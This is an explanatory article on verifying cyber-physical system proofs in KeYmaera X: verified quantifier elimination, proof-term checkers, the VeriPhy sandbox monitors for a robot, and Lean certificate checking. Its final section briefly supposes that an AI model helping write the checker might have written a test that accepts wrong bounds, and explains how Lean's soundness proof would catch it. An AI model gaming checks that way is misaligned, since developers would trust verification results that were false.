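In *Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic*, Scharager, Cordwell and colleagues (2021) got a more usable result by verifying a narrower method, which eliminates a variable that appears with degree at most two.

The car's arithmetic is within its reach. The claim that v + A·t ≥ 0 for all t ≥ 0 fails exactly when some t satisfies both t ≥ 0 and v + A·t < 0. These two conditions can change only at the roots of t and v + A·t, so three test points are enough:

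- A very large negative t, written −∞, never satisfies t ≥ 0.
- The point t = 0 satisfies both conditions if v < 0.
- A point just after the root of v + A·t, written −v/A + ε, satisfies both if A < 0 and v ≥ 0. The expression is zero at the root, so it is negative just afterwards only if its slope A is negative. The root itself is then nonnegative only if v is.

So the claim fails exactly when v < 0 or A < 0, and it holds exactly when both are nonnegative.

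The substitution is "virtual" because −∞ and ε are not real numbers. The procedure writes an ordinary formula with the same effect instead of inserting them. It treats square roots the same way, replacing a + b√c = 0 with ab ≤ 0 ∧ a² = b²c.

The method can get stuck, because eliminating one variable may raise the degree of another. Eliminating x from x² = 2 and xy² + 2y + 1 = 0 leaves an equation of degree four in y. The Isabelle proof, about 23,000 lines long, therefore guarantees that the output is equivalent to the input, but not that the method eliminates every quantifier. Kosaian and colleagues can pass whatever is left to their complete procedure and still have a correctness proof for the combination, but that procedure is slow, which limits how much this helps in practice.

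Scharager and colleagues exported the code to Standard ML, and it solved 304 of 378 benchmark problems with a limit of 30 seconds each. Wolfram Engine solved 322 when restricted to virtual substitution, and the solver SMT-RAT solved 191 in its quantifier elimination mode. Redlog, Z3 and the unrestricted Wolfram Engine solved almost all the problems, since they can fall back on other algorithms and some have had decades of tuning.

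The tests also exposed wrong answers. The team gave the solvers problems together with their negations, and a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Redlog gave contradictory answers 96 times, and SMT-RAT did so 41 times in its satisfiability mode, where it ignored quantifiers without warning. Redlog's developers fixed the errors after hearing about them, and the newer version gave no contradictory answers on the same problems.

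Z3 and Wolfram Engine, which KeYmaera X uses, never contradicted themselves, and their answers agreed with the other consistent tools. This is fairly good evidence that they are reliable, although it covers only a few hundred problems and the 2021 versions. The Redlog result is still a reason for caution, because Redlog was an established solver and its errors had gone unnoticed for a long time.

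### What KeYmaera X would have to trust instead

If KeYmaera X used one of these verified procedures, its users would no longer have to trust the arithmetic algorithm. They would have to trust some other things:

- Isabelle's core, which checked the correctness proof.
- The definition of what a formula means, which is short enough to read.
- Isabelle's code generator, which turns the verified definitions into Standard ML. Other researchers have verified part of this step.
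- The Standard ML compiler.
- The code that translates a KeYmaera X formula into the procedure's input format.

The exchange looks favourable because the code generator and compiler contain nothing specific to polynomials and many other projects depend on them, whereas a solver such as Mathematica contains a great deal of specialised mathematics. The translation code would be new, however, and would need its own checks.

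KeYmaera X seems not to have replaced its unverified arithmetic solvers yet. In 2021, Scharager and colleagues called them a "weak link" in its proofs. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026), by Doll and Shames, who work outside Platzer's group, contrasts KeYmaera X's use of Mathematica and similar tools with Lean, where one small kernel checks everything. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (November 2026), by Qian and Platzer, still describes KeYmaera X as relying on Z3 or Mathematica for its arithmetic goals.

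A cautious user could translate the stored arithmetic facts of low degree by hand and check them with the verified virtual substitution code. No verified procedure from Platzer's group is yet fast enough to help with facts of higher degree in several variables, which the larger case studies may well produce.

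## Rechecking a finished proof with a separate program

The machine-checked soundness proofs cover the rules of dL but not the Scala code that applies them in KeYmaera X, so a bug in the kernel could still cause it to accept a false theorem. If KeYmaera X records every step of a finished proof, a separate program can recheck them. A false theorem would then be accepted only if the second program made the same mistake.

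### Proof terms

KeYmaera X did not originally keep such a record, because its proof object does not store the steps already taken. Fulton and Platzer (2016) designed a format for the record, called a proof term, in *A Logic of Proofs for Differential Dynamic Logic*. They write e : φ to mean that the term e is a proof of the formula φ.

The smallest terms are constants, one for each dL axiom and one for each arithmetic fact. Larger terms combine smaller ones, for instance by applying a uniform substitution, joining two proofs with "and", or using an equivalence in one direction. Fulton and Platzer's example proves [x := 0 ∪ x := 1] x ≥ 0, which means that x is nonnegative after a program sets it to either 0 or 1. Its term has these parts:

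| Part of the term | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Axiom for "or", with x := 0, x := 1 and x ≥ 0 filled in | [x := 0 ∪ x := 1] x ≥ 0 ↔ [x := 0] x ≥ 0 ∧ [x := 1] x ≥ 0 |
| Assignment axiom, with 0 filled in | [x := 0] x ≥ 0 ↔ 0 ≥ 0 |
| Assignment axiom, with 1 filled in | [x := 1] x ≥ 0 ↔ 1 ≥ 0 |
| Two arithmetic constants | 0 ≥ 0 and 1 ≥ 0 |

Using the assignment equivalences from right to left turns the arithmetic facts into claims about the two assignments. The term joins those claims with "and", and the first equivalence then gives the conclusion. A checker only has to confirm each step, including that each substitution is admissible, without searching for a proof.

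Fulton and Platzer prove that whenever e : φ is derivable in their system, φ has a proof in dL. Their proof shows how to turn each kind of term into dL steps, and their first checker worked the same way. However, the checker ran those steps in KeYmaera X's own kernel, so a kernel bug would have affected the check too. Users also had to write the terms by hand. At the time, Fulton and Platzer doubted that moving dL proofs into a proof assistant would help much, because Coq's core is much larger than KeYmaera X's.

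### A checker outside KeYmaera X

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a system of the same name that turns a proved dL model into a program for a real machine. As part of that system, the team added an exporter to KeYmaera X that writes proof terms automatically, and they wrote and verified an independent checker for those terms in Isabelle/HOL.

The checker adds about 7,000 lines to the 2017 soundness proof. Much of the new work covers features that practical proofs need, such as systems of differential equations and the rules for ordinary logical connectives. The main theorem is that if every arithmetic fact in a proof term is true and the checker accepts the term, the resulting formula is valid.

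The project's proofs run to about 200,000 steps, and tests on shorter ones suggested that Isabelle would need days to check them. The team therefore rewrote the checker by hand in HOL4, another proof assistant, which has a mature tool for producing programs in the language CakeML. CakeML's developers have proved that its compiler produces machine code that behaves as the source program does. The compiled checker took 6.5 seconds on the team's main example.

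A proof that exploited the 2017 renaming bug would have passed KeYmaera X's kernel, but a verified checker would reject the renaming in its proof term. This protects only proofs that someone exports and rechecks. Bohrer and colleagues did not try to support every KeYmaera X proof, because the prover keeps changing.

### From a model to a running program

The main example is a robot that must not drive into an obstacle:

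d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] d ≥ 0

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, V is the top speed, and ε is the longest time between two runs of the controller. The controller, ctrl, can always stop the robot by setting its speed v to 0. If d ≥ ε·V, it can instead choose any speed from 0 to V. The physical part, or plant, follows d' = −v for at most ε. With a top speed of 25 cm/s and a delay of 0.22 seconds, the robot may drive only if it is at least 5.5 cm from the obstacle.

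No computer can run this model directly, since it leaves the speed open and uses exact real numbers. VeriPhy gets from the model to machine code as follows:

1. KeYmaera X proves the model safe.
2. ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, derives two monitors from the model and its proof. A monitor is a formula that compares measured values with what the model allows. KeYmaera X then proves the safety of a program, called the sandbox, that wraps these monitors around any controller.
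3. The exporter writes out that safety proof, and the verified checker goes through it again.
4. An Isabelle proof justifies replacing real numbers with intervals whose endpoints are 32-bit integers.
5. The CakeML compiler turns the sandbox into machine code.

The controller monitor checks each decision before the robot acts on it. Apart from some bookkeeping conditions, it requires the new speed v⁺ to satisfy

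(d ≥ ε·V ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0

If the decision fails this test, the sandbox stops the robot instead. The controller itself can therefore be ordinary unverified code.

The plant monitor checks the next sensor reading. If t⁺ is the time since the last decision and d⁺ the new distance, it requires

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v·(ε − t⁺)

So the robot must have enough room left to keep its current speed until the controller runs again. The model predicts a distance of d − v·t⁺, but no real sensor reading would match that exactly, and the looser condition is enough for safety. If this check fails, the program raises an alarm and can try to stop the robot, but no theorem guarantees that stopping will be enough.

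Interval arithmetic makes both tests computable. Each value has a lower and an upper bound, and a comparison can be true, false or unknown. For example, if x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1, then x < x + y is unknown because y could be zero. Bohrer and colleagues prove that whenever the interval calculation gives "true", the formula is true of the real values inside the intervals. The sandbox treats "unknown" as a failed test, so imprecise arithmetic can make it stop the robot unnecessarily but cannot make it accept an unsafe decision.

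### What VeriPhy leaves to trust

Bohrer and colleagues list what users of VeriPhy still have to trust:

- The cores of HOL4 and Isabelle, which they put at about 12,000 lines, and the hand translation of definitions from one to the other.
- The hand-written parser that reads proof terms. The checker prints the formula it has proved, so a user can compare it with the intended one.
- The arithmetic solver.
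- Memory isolation, so that the unverified controller cannot overwrite the sandbox's data.

The solver seems the most serious weakness, because neither KeYmaera X nor the checker would catch a wrong answer from it. Solvers that produce certificates would fit the proof-term format, but the team did not use them because none was fast enough yet. The quantifier elimination procedures that Platzer's group later verified could in principle solve this problem if they were faster.

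The theorem about the compiled program also assumes that the user-supplied functions for reading the sensors and controlling the motors behave as specified in about 150 lines of HOL4. In particular, the sensors must return the true values. The theorem does not cover a program that runs out of memory.

### Tests on a robot and in simulation

The team tested the sandbox on a GoPiGo3, a small robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi computer. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10 to 25 cm/s, with 180 to 220 milliseconds between control decisions. The team tried one controller that behaved correctly and another designed to switch to top speed near the obstacle. The sandbox overrode the faulty controller about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away from it.

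In simulation, the plant monitor tolerated small sensor disturbances and detected both large disturbances and an obstacle that moved maliciously. Limited precision was not a problem because the program measured distance in micrometres, and 75 cm needs only 20 of the 32 available bits.

These tests show that the sandbox can run on cheap hardware without constant false alarms, but not that the theorem's assumptions held exactly. The proof requires correct sensor readings, while the laser sensor could be off by 3 cm in either direction and detected obstacles about 94% of the time. The team kept a safety margin of about 3 cm to allow for sensor and motor errors.

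In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) call this first robot "overly simplistic" because it moves in a straight line and changes speed instantly. They used VeriPhy for a vehicle that accelerates and steers along curves in AirSim, a driving simulator. A tolerance around the planned path allows for differences between the model and the simulated physics. The formal guarantee still assumes perfect sensing and a planner that chooses safe waypoints. More aggressive controllers broke the model's assumptions more often.

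### Certificates for computed bounds

Proof terms record proofs that KeYmaera X has already found. For complicated differential equations, other programs, such as reachability tools, are often better at finding the answer. Reachability tools compute bounds on the states a system can reach from a set of initial states within a given time. They are large programs that rely on rounded floating-point arithmetic, so their bounds can be wrong. Qian and Platzer leave the tools unverified and check a certificate for each result, as people already do for programs that solve large problems in propositional logic.

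The certificates use Taylor models, which combine a polynomial approximation of the solution with an interval for the error. One of Qian and Platzer's examples is x' = x², with a starting value z between 1 and 5/4, over 1/8 of a time unit. The polynomial is r(z, t) = z + z²·t, and the claim is that the true solution stays within 1/8 of it.

To check the claim, take any continuous function f that stays within 1/8 of r, and compute

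z + ∫₀ᵗ f(s)² ds

Applied to the true solution, this formula returns the same solution. Qian and Platzer bound the result for all such f and find that it differs from r by between −3/64 and 21/256, which is strictly inside the allowed ±1/8. The claim is therefore correct, because as long as the solution stays in the allowed band, this bound places it strictly inside, so it can never reach the edge.

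A full certificate contains one Taylor model for each short time step and shows that each step starts where the last one could have ended. Qian and Platzer prove that every certificate that passes these tests with a small margin has a proof in dL. KeYmaera X can therefore check such certificates without any change to its kernel.

### The Lean checker

Qian and Platzer also wrote a faster checker in the proof assistant Lean. It builds on dLean, a formalization of dL that Enes and Prebet released as a software repository in 2026. Like the 2017 formalizations, dLean represents formulas as data. The checker's soundness theorem is:

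for every certificate π and safety formula Φ, if check(π, Φ) = true, then Φ is valid

The safety formulas cover only systems that start in a given set, follow polynomial differential equations for a bounded time, and must satisfy some condition throughout. They do not cover models with a controller in a loop.

The theorem depends on how dLean defines formulas and validity. Lean's list of the axioms behind a checked result includes no axioms of dL, so Lean must have checked a proof of any dL rule that the argument uses. dLean's full title mentions uniform substitution, but the checker's theorem does not show how much of KeYmaera X's calculus dLean has proved sound.

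### Seventeen certificates

Qian and Platzer took ten safety problems from the past decade of the annual competition for such tools and extracted 17 certificates from the results of three of them:

| Tool | Certificates | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Flow* | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| JuliaReach | 5 | 0 | 5 |

For all but one of the rejected certificates, the very first time step failed the test.

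The test can reject a correct bound. For example, if x' = 10x and x starts at 0, the solution stays at 0, so x does stay between −1 and 1 for one time unit. But the test must consider every function in that band, including the constant 1, for which the integral is 10t. That leaves the band after a tenth of a time unit. The soundness theorem also covers only acceptance, so it does not rule out rejections caused by an overly strict checker or a mistake in extracting the certificate.

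Qian and Platzer therefore looked for wrong bounds directly by running the tools' own code, without extracting certificates. They gave Flow* the equation x' = x² with starting values from 7/8 to 9/8 and a time limit of 1/1024. Flow* reported SAFE for the claim that x never exceeds 9447563/8388608, or about 1.12623727. The exact solution is x₀/(1 − x₀·t), which from x₀ = 9/8 reaches about 1.12623732 just before the time limit, so the claim is false by about 5 parts in 100 million.

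JuliaReach's solver made a similar error on the same equation. Starting from x = 1, it gave an upper bound at time 1/8 that was about 0.0000018 below the true value of 8/7.

Errors this small would rarely decide whether a car hits something. But these tools are supposed to give bounds that are certain to hold, and their output did not include a warning. The examples also show that the rejections were worth investigating, though they do not prove that any of the nine rejected bounds was wrong.

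### What the speed costs

The Lean checker is much faster than the one in KeYmaera X. On the first Robertson problem, a model of a chemical reaction, Lean checked all 10,001 steps in 103 seconds, while KeYmaera X took 459 seconds to check the first 10. At that rate, KeYmaera X would need more than five days for the whole certificate. On most of the other problems, it could not finish one step in a reasonable time. Qian and Platzer attribute the slowness mainly to how KeYmaera X does arithmetic, since it sends even calculations with concrete numbers to an outside solver.

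Lean's speed comes partly from the command native_decide. Normally, Lean's kernel works through a calculation itself before accepting the result, which would be very slow for certificates of up to 767 megabytes. With native_decide, Lean compiles the checker to machine code, runs it, and accepts the answer. This adds Lean's compiler and runtime to the trusted base. Lean shows this by listing an extra axiom for native evaluation alongside its three standard ones.

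VeriPhy used a verified compiler but assumed that the arithmetic was correct, whereas the Lean checker does its own arithmetic but relies on an unverified compiler.

For that arithmetic, Qian and Platzer use *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026), a library developed and verified in Lean. Rounding can remove the small differences that a bound depends on. In one 24-bit format, multiplying 1 + 2⁻⁹ by 1 − 2⁻⁹ and then subtracting 1 gives 0 if the computer rounds after the multiplication, although the exact answer is −2⁻¹⁸. FloatLib includes operations that round outwards, so that an interval still contains the true result.

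George and colleagues prove that each fast routine in their certified interface gives the same result as a slower exact specification. They also compared the library's binary arithmetic with an independent test suite on more than 102 million cases and found no differences. Their proofs cover the Lean functions but not the machine instructions that Lean's compiler produces.

### Code written with an AI model

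Qian and Platzer used an AI model, OpenAI's GPT Astra, to help implement both checkers. They themselves developed the completeness theorem and the structure of its proofs.

The Lean checker's soundness theorem limits the harm that bad code could do. If the AI model had written a test that accepted some wrong bounds, the theorem would have been false, and Lean would not have accepted a proof of it. Lean's list of axioms would also reveal an unfinished proof. The kernel gives similar protection in KeYmaera X.

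The theorem does not protect against a wrong definition of validity or against someone entering the wrong safety formula. The 2017 proofs share the first limit. Lean also lets programmers replace a function in compiled code without proving that the two versions agree, and native_decide would run the replacement. A reviewer of the checker should therefore read the definitions and the final formula, and look for such replacements.
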